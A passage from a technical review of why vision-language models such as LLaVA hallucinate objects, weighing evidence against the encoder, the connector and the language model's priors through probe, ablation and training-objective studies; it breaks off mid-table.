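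Shukor and Cord had already found that the similarity between visual and text vectors depends on where one measures it. In a LLaVA-1.5 variant with a frozen language model, the average vectors had a similarity of about 0.15 in the main stream between layers and 0.58 inside the layers, which contain the attention and feed-forward networks. Visual and text inputs also relied on largely the same weights. When they deleted the 30% of weights that mattered least for one kind of input, the network usually still worked on the others with a small loss in performance. They call this convergence implicit multimodal alignment because no part of the training is designed to produce it.

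They also link this similarity to hallucination. They compared successive checkpoints of one system and four variants of LLaVA-1.5, three of which had frozen language models. Similarity rose during training, and systems with higher similarity hallucinated less on POPE and in COCO captions. They conclude that poor internal alignment is the main cause of hallucination.

The evidence is a correlation, and both comparisons have obvious confounders. A system improves at many things during training, and Shukor and Cord report that similarity also rose with general task performance. The four variants differ in whether the language model was frozen, whether the connector had a first stage of training, and what kind of connector it was, any of which could change similarity and hallucination independently. The models also had at most 7 billion weights.

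Testing whether alignment causes hallucination requires changing the alignment and measuring the effect. Jing and colleagues added a training objective that pulled each projected image towards its own caption and away from other captions. Three versions of this training raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random split from 87.4% to between 88.0% and 88.6%, but lowered it on the adversarial split from 85.1% to between 84.3% and 84.6%. Jing and colleagues concede that object hallucination "may not be directly related to alignment".

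Their results on AMBER are less negative. Scores rose from 83 to between 87 and 91 for the existence of objects and from 64 to between 75 and 78 for attributes, but fell for relations. The version with an improved CLIP encoder did better on all three, scoring 93, 81 and 69. The paper does not report how much the new objective raised the similarity, so the weak effect on POPE could mean that alignment matters little or that the training hardly changed it.

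Saini, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue for the opposite fault, that systems align visual vectors too closely with text and so add a linguistic bias that obscures fine visual detail. They trace the bias to a few dominant directions that text vectors share and propose removing those directions from the visual vectors. Visual vectors could have this bias and still have low similarity to individual captions, because a component common to all text carries no information about a particular picture. But this leaves cosine similarity of little use for diagnosing the fault. Xu and colleagues interpret low similarity as inaccurate vision, while Jing and colleagues interpret it as a failure of the connector.

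### A detector on the same encoder

In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attached a pre-trained object-detection network to the encoder of MiniGPT-v2, a successor to MiniGPT-4. They compared the detector's findings with MiniGPT-v2's own answers on 3,000 POPE questions.

| | System answered correctly | System answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 2,396 | 308 |
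| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 |

Shang and colleagues report that in 74.58% of hallucinations the detector was right and the system wrong, and they conclude that the main fault lies in the connection. The percentage is oddly defined as 308 divided by 413, the number of cases where the detector and system disagreed. That total includes 105 cases the system answered correctly and leaves out 191 it answered wrongly. The system gave 499 wrong answers, and the detector was right in 308 of those cases, or 61.7%.

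Most of those errors were not hallucinations in the strict sense either. MiniGPT-v2's precision of 88.28% and recall of 76.87% imply about 347 misses and 153 false affirmations. Even if the detector was right in all 153 false affirmations, at least half of the 308 cases must be misses. The table shows that the encoder often supports a better answer than the system gives, mainly about objects that are present, but not whether the connector or the language model failed to use the evidence. The detector also has its own trained layers, so it may extract information that is hard to read directly from the features.

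The proposed remedy provides little evidence about the connection. Shang and colleagues wrote the detected objects and their positions into the prompt, which raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.8%. Adding 20 trainable tokens, with the rest of the system frozen, raised it to 90.0%. The detector alone was right on 2,704 of the 3,000 questions, or 90.1%, so the system may have learned to repeat the detector's output. With the 20 tokens but no detection results, accuracy was 82.6%, slightly below the original 83.3%, and with 100 tokens it fell to 77.7%. If the tokens had repaired the link between vision and language, they should have helped even without the detection results.

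### Recognising something too late

Factual recall provides the clearest case of a faulty connection between two working parts. A system shown a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country it is in has to recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 systems on such questions. They discarded every question where the system could not name what was in the picture, and compared the remaining answers with those of a language model that received the name as text. For this comparison, they used the system's original language model where a separate one existed.

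Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model. Pixtral-Large, which has 124 billion weights, answered 56% correctly, compared with 68% for its original language model. The two Gemma 3 models, which were trained on images and text together from the start, did no worse with pictures, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better.

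Venhoff and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. In text models, feed-forward networks in the early layers retrieve facts about a named subject. They trained linear probes to identify the pictured object from the model's vectors for the words in the question. In three LLaVA-type systems, the probes did poorly until the middle or later layers, after the early feed-forward networks had already run. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probes succeeded from the first layers.

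This does not contradict Krojer and colleagues, who could interpret most visual tokens at every layer. They examined the image tokens, whereas this result comes from probing the question tokens. The image content may be readable in the visual tokens from the first layer and reach the question tokens only in later layers.

As a causal test, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that only the text model answered correctly and copied the outputs of its early feed-forward networks into the LLaVA systems. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, against 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. They chose positions expected to push the system towards the text model's answer, so part of the advantage comes from that choice. LLaVA's training had also changed its language model, so some of the lost recall may be due to forgetting.

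The experiment excludes object hallucination because it keeps only the pictures that a system has identified correctly. Jing and colleagues' results from alignment training suggest that the two problems are separate. The training barely changed POPE scores but raised accuracy on questions about famous people and places from 78.4% to about 84%. Their improved CLIP encoder did not raise accuracy on those questions. A closer fit between visual and text vectors may help a system recall facts about an object more than it helps the system decide whether the object is there.

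### Things that have no name

A language model may also use visual information well only when it has a word for what is shown. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed systems a marked point in one picture and asked which of four marked points in another picture matched it, so guessing would score 25%. Some points had familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. A second version of the task used common shapes, such as stars, and randomly generated squiggles. The researchers also bypassed the systems' answers by comparing the visual vectors inside the language model and picking the most similar option.

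| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct answer (%) | After written reasoning (%) | From internal vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |

The last column uses whichever layer worked best, which inflates its scores somewhat. Even so, the vectors distinguished the squiggles far better than the answers did, so the connector had passed on the necessary detail. Written reasoning made the answers about squiggles worse because the system described them in words that did not fit. In one example from Gemma 3, the token for a squiggle decoded to the word "legs".

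Teaching the model names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Shahgir and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to call each squiggle by an arbitrary everyday word, such as "anchor". Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0%, although the naming exercises did not involve comparing squiggles across pictures. When the names were meaningless six-character strings instead, accuracy reached 62.8%.

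The model did not need names to match shapes. When the researchers instead trained the same model directly on matching squiggles, it scored 98.7% on new squiggles of similar complexity and over 99% on simple mazes, which it had never seen and had no learned labels for. The model could therefore compare visual details directly, but its earlier training had not taught it to.

This is good evidence that a system can receive visual information and fail to use it, but it is a weaker explanation of the errors that POPE and CHAIR count. Both tests use COCO's 80 categories, which all have common names, so a missing word cannot explain why a system reports a fork that isn't there. The finding fits unfamiliar objects and hard-to-describe details better, because there a system may give the nearest description it has.

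## Does the encoder hold the right answer when the system gives the wrong one?

Suppose LLaVA reports a fork on a table that has none. If the vision encoder is the source of the error, its features for that picture should be hard to tell from those for a table with a fork. On the other two views, the features show that the fork is missing, and the error arises later. The most direct test of the encoder view is therefore to check whether the encoder's features contain the right answer for pictures the system gets wrong. This test can't distinguish between the other two views, because both predict that the features contain the right answer.

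Researchers have three ways to check whether the encoder holds the right answer. Phrase matching compares CLIP's vector for the picture with its vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a fork". It needs no training, but it relies on CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. A linear probe must be trained on labelled pictures. The third method is to check the system's own answer, which tests every part of the system at once, including its ability to follow the question. The three methods can give very different results for the same encoder.

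### CLIP on the questions that LLaVA gets wrong

*NoLan* applies phrase matching to LLaVA-1.5's failures. The experiment took questions from POPE's random split that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and gave them to LLaVA's own CLIP encoder. CLIP's answer counted as yes if the picture and the phrase were similar enough. Its accuracy was 83.01%, with a precision of 83.71% and a recall of 98.33%. The paper concludes that the encoder can detect objects even when the system hallucinates, and that the main cause is the language model's priors. (Jing and colleagues had obtained a similar CLIP score and took it as evidence against the encoder.)

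The paper counts every wrong answer as a hallucination and does not separate misses from false affirmations. Its three scores are enough to separate them, though the calculation that follows is not in the paper. Let $\pi$ be the share of failures in which the object is present, $R$ the recall and $P$ the precision. CLIP wrongly rejects $\pi(1-R)$ of the cases and wrongly accepts $\pi R(1-P)/P$, and together these are all its errors:

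$$\pi\left[(1-R) + \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}\right] = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

$$\pi\,(0.0167 + 0.1913) = 0.1699 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \approx 0.817$$

So in about 82% of the cases, the object was present and LLaVA missed it. Answering yes to every question would score about 82%, just over one percentage point less than CLIP.

The object was absent in the remaining 18.3% of cases. CLIP wrongly accepted the object in $0.817 \times 0.1913 \approx 0.156$ of all cases, or about 85% of those where it was absent.

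Other figures in the paper support this split. With ordinary decoding, LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 92.13% and a recall of 72.80% on the 3,000 questions. That implies about 408 misses and 93 false affirmations, so 81% of the errors were misses. If CLIP answered these same questions, it accepted about 401 of the 408 objects LLaVA-1.5 missed and rejected about 14 of the 93 it wrongly affirmed. These counts are estimates, since neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of cases or the similarity threshold.

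The missing threshold matters because CLIP said yes to about 96% of the questions. A stricter threshold would have rejected more absent objects but also more present ones, and the published scores do not show how good that trade-off would be. At the threshold used, CLIP would get about 57% of such failures right if they were split equally between present and absent objects.

The experiment therefore does not rule out the encoder as a source of hallucination. Even for misses, accepting 98% of present objects is weak evidence that CLIP recognizes them, because the same test accepts 85% of absent ones. Some of the misses are probably label errors too. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of POPE's yes labels were wrong, or about 140 of the 1,500. Where LLaVA correctly denied one of those objects and CLIP affirmed it, LLaVA's answer was scored as wrong and CLIP's as right.

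### Answers with and without the picture

The case against the language model in *NoLan* rests on a second comparison. It takes the probabilities that LLaVA-1.5 gives to possible next tokens with the picture, $p_m$, and those that its language model gives from the question alone, $p_u$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

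The measure is zero when the model's output is identical with and without the picture. It averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, so on average the picture changed the output less when the answer was wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and a larger LLaVA-1.5 answers "seven" with or without the picture.

An overpowering prior would produce this pattern, but so would weak evidence from the encoder or the connector. The pattern would appear even if the prior favoured neither answer. Suppose the text alone always gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. If a picture raises one answer to 95%, the divergence is 0.49. If it raises the answer only to 60%, the divergence is 0.02. Less probable answers are wrong more often, so the wrong answers will have a lower average divergence.

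The appendix supports the comparison with a derivation that starts by defining a visual hallucination as an answer that hardly depends on the picture. That definition already contains much of the conclusion. It excludes wrong answers that depend heavily on the picture, such as mistaking a scooter for a motorcycle.

A general bias towards "no" doesn't explain why most of LLaVA-1.5's errors are misses, either. Without the pictures, the model answered "yes" for about 45% of the present objects and 50% of the absent ones, so it had hardly any such bias. Its prior may still favour "no" for particular objects.

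The proposed remedy, also called NoLan, subtracts the text-only scores $l_u$ from the normal scores $l_m$:

$$l_{\text{new}} = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u)$$

The simple version sets $\alpha = 1$. NoLan-Plus varies $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.6, using higher values when the outputs with and without the picture are more alike. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall on POPE's random split.

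| Model | Decoding | Accuracy (%) | Absent objects affirmed, per 100 | Present objects missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.3 | 6 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NoLan-Plus | 87.0 | 2 | 24 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Ordinary | 80.7 | 18 | 21 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | NoLan-Plus | 85.7 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ordinary | 83.7 | 0.5 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NoLan-Plus | 88.6 | 6 | 16 |

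Accuracy rose in all three models, but the errors changed in different ways. LLaVA hallucinated less and missed fewer objects. InstructBLIP hallucinated much less but missed more objects. Qwen2.5-VL missed half as many objects, but its false affirmations rose from about 8 to 96 in 1,500. If the language prior were the main cause of hallucination, subtracting it should not increase false affirmations.

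Part of the gain probably comes from reducing randomness in the answers, not from correcting priors. Ordinary decoding in these tests samples answers at random, so a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% still answers "no" 30% of the time. If the text alone favours neither answer, subtracting the text-only prediction with $\alpha = 1$ squares the odds from 70:30 to 49:9, which raises the probability of "yes" to 84%. The system then gives its more likely answer more often, without any change in which answer that is. Jing and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured 87.4% and 88.5% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random split, at least as good as NoLan-Plus.

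On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, 76% of LLaVA-1.5's answers contained a hallucination. NoLan-Plus reduced this to 68%, or about eight fewer answers.

### Breeds, counts and positions

Linear probes do not use CLIP's text encoder. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the outputs of the image encoder, the connector and the language model, and compared the probes' predictions with the systems' written answers. The systems chose their answers from a list of options. The tasks were naming common objects, naming dog breeds and bird species, counting up to four objects, and telling whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another.

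| Task | System | Encoder probe (%) | Connector probe (%) | Language model probe (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Common objects | BLIP-2 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 72.2 | 48.5 |
| Breeds and species | LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Breeds and species | BLIP-2 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 39.3 | 16.8 |
| Counting | LLaVA-1.5 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
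| Counting | BLIP-2 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| Position | LLaVA-1.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Position | BLIP-2 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 27.7 | 25.0 |

On breeds and species, where guessing scores 6.6%, accuracy fell about four points across the connector in LLaVA-1.5 and almost not at all in BLIP-2. Nearly all of the drop came after the connector. Chandhok and colleagues attribute it to poor joint fine-tuning of the connector and the language model. A larger language model helped only partly. On dog breeds, the accuracy of LLaVA-NEXT's written answers rose from 31.0% with 7 billion weights to 49.4% with 34 billion, while the encoder probe scored about 91%.

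Some of BLIP-2's drop reflects trouble with the question format. BLIP-2 scored 25.0% on counting and position, exactly the guessing rate, and had no training in following instructions. InstructBLIP, which had that training, counted correctly 82.0% of the time.

The position results run the other way, with LLaVA-1.5 answering better than the probe on its encoder. The version with 13 billion weights reached 74.0%. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss. But the language model receives the picture only through the encoder. With $Y$ for the correct answer and $I$ for the information that one quantity carries about another, a fixed question gives

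$$I(Y;\text{answer}) \;\le\; I(Y;\text{connector output}) \;\le\; I(Y;\text{encoder features})$$

Later steps can make information easier to use, but they cannot create it. Vicuna scored 25.6% without the picture, so it was not getting the positions from the text. The encoder's features must therefore have contained more information about position than the probe found. The probes probably missed it because they used the average of all the patch vectors, which blurs where each object was. A successful probe shows that information is present, but a probe can also fail because its method misses information that is there.

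Probes on CLIP's image features scored higher than CLIP's own phrase matching, with 94.5% against 77.5% on breeds and species, 93.5% against 49.0% on counting, and 47.5% against 31.0% on position.

### What a trained probe is given

A linear probe computes one score per possible answer from the feature vector $\phi$ and picks the highest:

$$s = W\phi + b$$

The guessing rate of 6.6% implies 15 breeds. With 1,024 features, $W$ and $b$ therefore contain 15,375 numbers, all trained on labelled pictures of those breeds. This training gives the probe examples of every answer in a format made for the task, while LLaVA gets only the question. Chandhok and colleagues found that 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 1,100, concern dog breeds. The gap between 92.1% and 27.3% is partly due to this difference in training.

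Chandhok and colleagues also trained the probes on shuffled labels to check that they had not just memorised their training pictures. Accuracy fell to about chance. This shows that the features carry information about breeds, but not that the system ever learned to connect those features with the breeds' names.

CLIP's phrase matching is a fairer comparison, because it uses no labelled examples from the task either. It scores 77.5%, still far above LLaVA-1.5's 27.3%. But CLIP had learned breed names from web captions, and that knowledge is partly in the text encoder, which LLaVA leaves out.

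### Reading the features without training

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem in *Hidden in plain sight*. They used systems that join four different encoders to Vicuna, with only the connector trained and the encoders and Vicuna frozen. Only one of their six tasks, the depth task, which asks which of two objects is nearer, needed a trained readout of the features. Three of the other five use marked, lettered points like those in the tests by Shahgir and colleagues, and for these the researchers picked the point whose patch vector was most similar. They also tested each system with a blank picture.

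| Task | CLIP features (%) | CLIP system (%) | CLIP system, blank picture (%) | DINOv2 features (%) | DINOv2 system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
| Matching points in one scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Nearer object | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
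| Odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

On most tasks the CLIP system did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. DINOv2 had the best features on five of the six tasks, but the system built on it was never the best. The encoder can also be at fault, since CLIP's features scored only 29.5% on matching parts with the same function, where guessing gives 25%.

To locate the loss, Fu and colleagues repeated the readout after the connector and inside the language model. The features mostly remained usable, with some sharp drops in the last layer. Adding up to ten vectors to the prompt and training them on 1,000 examples helped only a little. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million trainable weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It also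 increased attention to the marked points in the matching tasks.

Fine-tuning gives the system the kind of examples that a trained probe receives, so the result is stronger evidence than a probe alone. But the best part to fine-tune is not always the part that caused the fault. A language model that cannot read the connector's output could learn to do so during fine-tuning, so the result fits both the connection view and the language-model view. The researchers also give the readout the positions of the points and the rule for comparing them, whereas the system has to find the letters in the picture and work out what kind of match the question requires.

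Newer systems show the same gap, but it narrows as the language model grows. Shahgir and colleagues found that the accuracy of direct answers about named object parts rose from 36.6% in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to 53.8% in the 8-billion version, while the accuracy of the readout from internal vectors stayed at about 69%.

### When the language model fills in what is missing

A right answer from the system does not prove that the encoder supplied all of it. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested whether LLaVA-type systems could identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear. They applied the logit lens to the visual tokens covering the part and recorded the rank $r$ of the correct word in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

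$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\log r}{\log |V|}$$

A score of 0.9 means the correct word ranks about third in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the kind of animal. The score uses the best patch in each region, which inflates it somewhat.

Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the language model made little difference, so the encoder had normally already added most of the needed information from the rest of the picture to those patches. Blocking it in both networks lowered the scores sharply. With the block only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss over its own layers. The 13-billion-parameter model recovered almost fully when the block covered the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, but it could not make up for a block on the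 earliest layers. Smaller models recovered less.

The damage was artificial and left the other patches able to exchange information, so the language model could work out from these intact patches that the picture showed a cat. Real weaknesses of CLIP may be harder to repair. The experiment also tested only parts that were present in the picture. A language model that infers an ear from the surrounding cat might infer a missing fork from the surrounding plates in the same way.

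The same study found that CLIP's text encoder was much worse than LLaVA at identifying these parts from the same kind of image features. So the 15% rejection rate calculated from *NoLan*'s figures may understate what the image encoder captures about absent objects.

### A fair test on absent objects

None of these experiments reads the features well on a large set of pictures in which a system affirmed an absent object. A test that did so would need several things:

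1. The failures should all be false affirmations, with people checking that the object really is absent. Misses need a separate score.
2. Each picture should have a close match that does contain the object, such as the same table with a fork. Otherwise a probe can learn that laid tables usually have forks, and it will make the same mistake as the system.
3. Researchers should train the probe and set its threshold on other pictures, then report how many absent objects it rejects and how many present ones it accepts. The probe should have access to the separate patch vectors, since an average can hide a small object.
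4. The system should receive the same labelled examples through light fine-tuning of its language model, with the encoder frozen.
5. The same readout should run before the connector, after it, and inside the language model.

The test should also count how often the system is right when the probe is wrong. Suppose two models that use the same features are each right 85% of the time and make unrelated errors. Each will be right on 85% of the cases the other gets wrong, although neither has better information. In Shang and colleagues' comparison, the detector was right on 62% of the cases the system got wrong, and the system was right on 35% of the cases the detector got wrong.

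If the probe rejected most of the absent forks at the encoder, the encoder view would be wrong for those pictures. If it succeeded before the connector but failed after it, the connector probably lost the information, although a more flexible readout might still find it. If the probe succeeded at both points, the remaining explanations would be the language prior and a poor fit between the parts. To separate these, researchers could keep the picture fixed and change the preceding text to make a fork more or less expected. If errors became more common as a fork became more expected, that would suggest the prior was the cause.

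POPE is too small for this measurement. LLaVA-1.5 made about 93 false affirmations on the random split, which would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points. With 400, the margin would be about five. Collections of misleading pictures like the one Augustin and colleagues built for DASH would be a better source of these errors.

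## Why errors survive joint training and what unfreezing changes

Training on paired images and text should correct a system that reports forks on tables that have none, because accurate captions of those tables do not mention forks. How well this works depends on which weights the training can change and how much the correction lowers the loss, the number that training reduces.

### Which weights the loss updates

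Multimodal training normally uses the same loss as text-only training. It penalises the system for giving a low probability to the next token of a reference text. For a picture $v$, a question $q$ and a reference text $x_1$ to $x_L$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\psi\left(x_i \mid H_v, q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}\right), \qquad H_v = C_\theta(f_\phi(v))$$

Here $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the weights of the encoder, the connector and the language model. If the encoder and the language model are frozen, as in MiniGPT-4, only $\theta$ changes. The chain rule gives the direction of the change:

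$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial H_v} \, \frac{\partial H_v}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor measures how the loss would change if the visual tokens changed. It comes from passing gradients back through the frozen language model, as Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did. The second factor converts the first into an update for the connector.

A connector can correct some errors this way. It can select useful features by giving the others weights near zero, and it can rescale the useful ones. In the earlier example of two nearly identical vectors, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), it could pass on the difference between the outer numbers multiplied by 100. It can also steer the language model, because visual tokens are part of the model's input, like words in a prompt. If the connector adds the same component to the tokens of every picture, that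 component works like a standing instruction, such as to write short captions.

If the vision encoder gives two pictures identical features, the connector cannot recover the details that distinguish them. It also cannot remove the language model's association between knives and forks, which may lead the model to report a fork when the picture shows a knife and a spoon. The connector can only counter that association by supplying stronger evidence for the spoon, and amplifying all visual evidence would also amplify features that wrongly resemble a fork.

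Gated cross-attention has the same limits, but its training starts differently. Flamingo's gates start at zero, so on the first step the gradient for every weight inside the new layers is also zero, and only the gates are updated. The new layers begin to learn once the gates have opened slightly. Training therefore starts with the language prior intact and has to add the image's influence. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gates from a small Flamingo, its overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became unstable. The gates help general performance, but this test did not measure hallucination.

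### Small rewards for using the picture

The loss gives the system little reason to use the picture when the text already predicts the next word. Suppose that after "a knife and a" the reference caption continues with "fork" 90% of the time and "spoon" 10% of the time, and that the language model has learned these odds. Its average loss on this word without the picture is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325 \text{ nats}$$

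A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The loss on a word is one nat when the model gave that word a probability of $1/e$, about 37%. Perfect vision would reduce the loss to zero, so vision can lower it by at most 0.325 nats on average. If the text left the two words equally likely, perfect vision would lower the loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

The gap is wider when the visual evidence is imperfect. The last column below assumes the visual evidence points to the right object 80% of the time.

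| Text alone favours the right word | Saved by perfect vision (nats) | Saved by vision that is right 80% of the time (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.073 |
| 99% of the time | 0.056 | 0.008 |

With the 90% prior and the 80% evidence, a perfectly trained model would still hallucinate. When the visual evidence points to a spoon, Bayes' rule gives the spoon a probability of

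$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31$$

The model should then give "fork" a probability of 69%. If it always writes the most probable word, it will report a fork every time, even when the table has only a spoon. More training with the same loss would not change this, because the model has already reached the lowest loss its evidence allows. Only better visual evidence or a different objective would help.

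The gradients are smaller too. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's score is the word's predicted probability, minus 1 if the word is correct. For "fork", the average size of this gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 with the 90% prior, compared with 0.5 with an even guess.

These figures assume only two possible words. If the remaining 10% were spread evenly over ten objects, perfect vision could reduce the loss by about 0.555 nats. Ignoring useful evidence also never lowers the loss. The argument explains why a model may be slow to learn to use the picture and why the prior may outweigh weak evidence, but it does not establish how much real hallucination comes from these effects.

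### Different training objectives

If the loss matters this much, changing it should change the amount of hallucination. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, tested this on a CLIP image encoder joined to BERT, an older text network they adapted to write captions. They trained versions of the system with different objectives on CC3M, a set of three million captioned pictures, then fine-tuned each on COCO captions. The figures are the percentages of captions that contained a hallucinated object.

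| Training before the COCO fine-tuning | COCO (%) | NoCaps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Contrastive loss, as in CLIP | 11.7 | 33.8 |
| Contrastive loss on words and patches, plus judging whether picture and text match | 11.5 | 33.1 |
| Next-token loss | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Next-token loss plus masked objects | 9.0 | 13.1 |

Training the model to match pictures with whole captions, using a contrastive loss, hardly affected hallucination, while training it to write captions more than halved hallucination on NoCaps, which contains less familiar objects. All versions used the same pictures, so extra data cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the contrastive loss does not train the model to choose words based on visual features.

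The masked-object loss hides every word in a caption that names an object in the picture and trains the model to fill in the gaps. Adding it reduced hallucinated captions on COCO by 17.4%, while hiding random words reduced them by only 1.7%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the loss restricts the model to visible objects. The result also fits the weak-reward argument, because the fork is harder to guess from the remaining text when the knife and the plate are hidden too. But the masked words came from the COCO and NoCaps object lists, which the CHAIR scores are also based on, so the training targeted the same words that the test measures.

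A training objective can also make hallucination worse. Builders of captioning systems often add a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards a high CIDEr score, which measures resemblance to human captions. For VinVL, this stage raised CIDEr on NoCaps from 83.1 to 87.5 but also raised the share of hallucinated captions from 21.2% to 32.1%. Naming a probable object can raise the average score even if the object is sometimes absent.

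### Attention heads that keep their old habits

A frozen language model cannot unlearn its priors, and unfreezing it may not be enough to fix hallucination errors. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) found signs of these limits in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose builders updated the whole language model on 665,000 examples.

They had the model describe 1,500 COCO pictures in detail and marked the hallucinated objects. Then they disabled one part of the language model at a time by setting its output to zero, a method called zero ablation. A part's influence is the average drop in the probability of the hallucinated words:

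$$I_c = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{hallucinated}} \left[\, p(x_t) - p_{\setminus c}(x_t) \,\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of hallucinated words, $p(x_t)$ is the normal probability of word $x_t$, and $p_{\setminus c}(x_t)$ is its probability without part $c$. The attention blocks had about 3.5 times the influence of the feed-forward networks, although they contain half as many weights.

Guo and colleagues had instead blamed the feed-forward networks, but they measured only how each part directly pushed a yes-or-no answer. An attention block's influence score also includes indirect effects, because disabling the block changes what every later feed-forward network receives. The score also does not separate hallucination from writing in general, since a part that the model needs for any noun will score high.

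To deal with this last problem, Yang and colleagues subtracted each head's influence on correctly named objects from its influence on hallucinated ones. They called the heads with the largest differences "hallucination heads". The top 20 of the model's 1,024 heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Switching off their attention to text whenever it became too strong cut the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 51.8% to 29.6%. When they chose the heads without the subtraction, the share fell only to 41.8%.

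The hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text tokens as on image tokens, while the heads at the other end of the ranking divided their attention more evenly. Reducing attention to text lowered hallucination, but increasing attention to the image did not. A preference for text is not harmful in itself, since some heads with the same preference had no effect on hallucination. Those heads may help keep the sentences fluent.

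To find out where the preference came from, Yang and colleagues gave Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built on, the same text with a placeholder instead of the picture. They compared how each head distributed its attention over the generated words in the two models. The cosine similarity was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top head of the opposite kind. They conclude that hallucination heads inherit much of their behaviour from the original language model.

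The results for MiniGPT-4 complicate this reading. The similarities were 0.93 and 0.59, but MiniGPT-4's language model is frozen, so both heads have the same weights as before. The lower figure must therefore come from the picture changing the head's behaviour. A high similarity may mean only that a head attends little to the picture, and it does not show that the head resisted training.

In a second, more direct experiment, Yang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning and measured how far each head's attention moved from its starting point over about 5,000 steps. The top three hallucination heads, which they call "lazy", changed noticeably more slowly than the top three non-hallucination heads. Training could change the lazy heads' weights, so freezing cannot explain why they persisted. They may have persisted because heads that predict most words correctly from the text receive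 little pressure to change, but this is a conjecture. The sample is also small, with six heads from one model, and the researchers chose them by their behaviour at the end of training.

Larger systems seem to have fewer such heads. Using a common threshold, Yang and colleagues found 42 in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA, 37 in the 13-billion and 10 in the 34-billion. The three also differ in training data and image resolution, so size may not be the reason.

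### Retraining selected heads

If ordinary tuning doesn't change the hallucination heads, training could target them. Yang and colleagues trained with the next-token loss plus a penalty for attention to text, and updated only 30 hallucination heads and the final word-scoring layer. Training took 200 steps and less than 3% of the computation of LLaVA's instruction tuning.

| Weights updated in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) | Hallucinated share of named objects (%) |
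|---|---|---|
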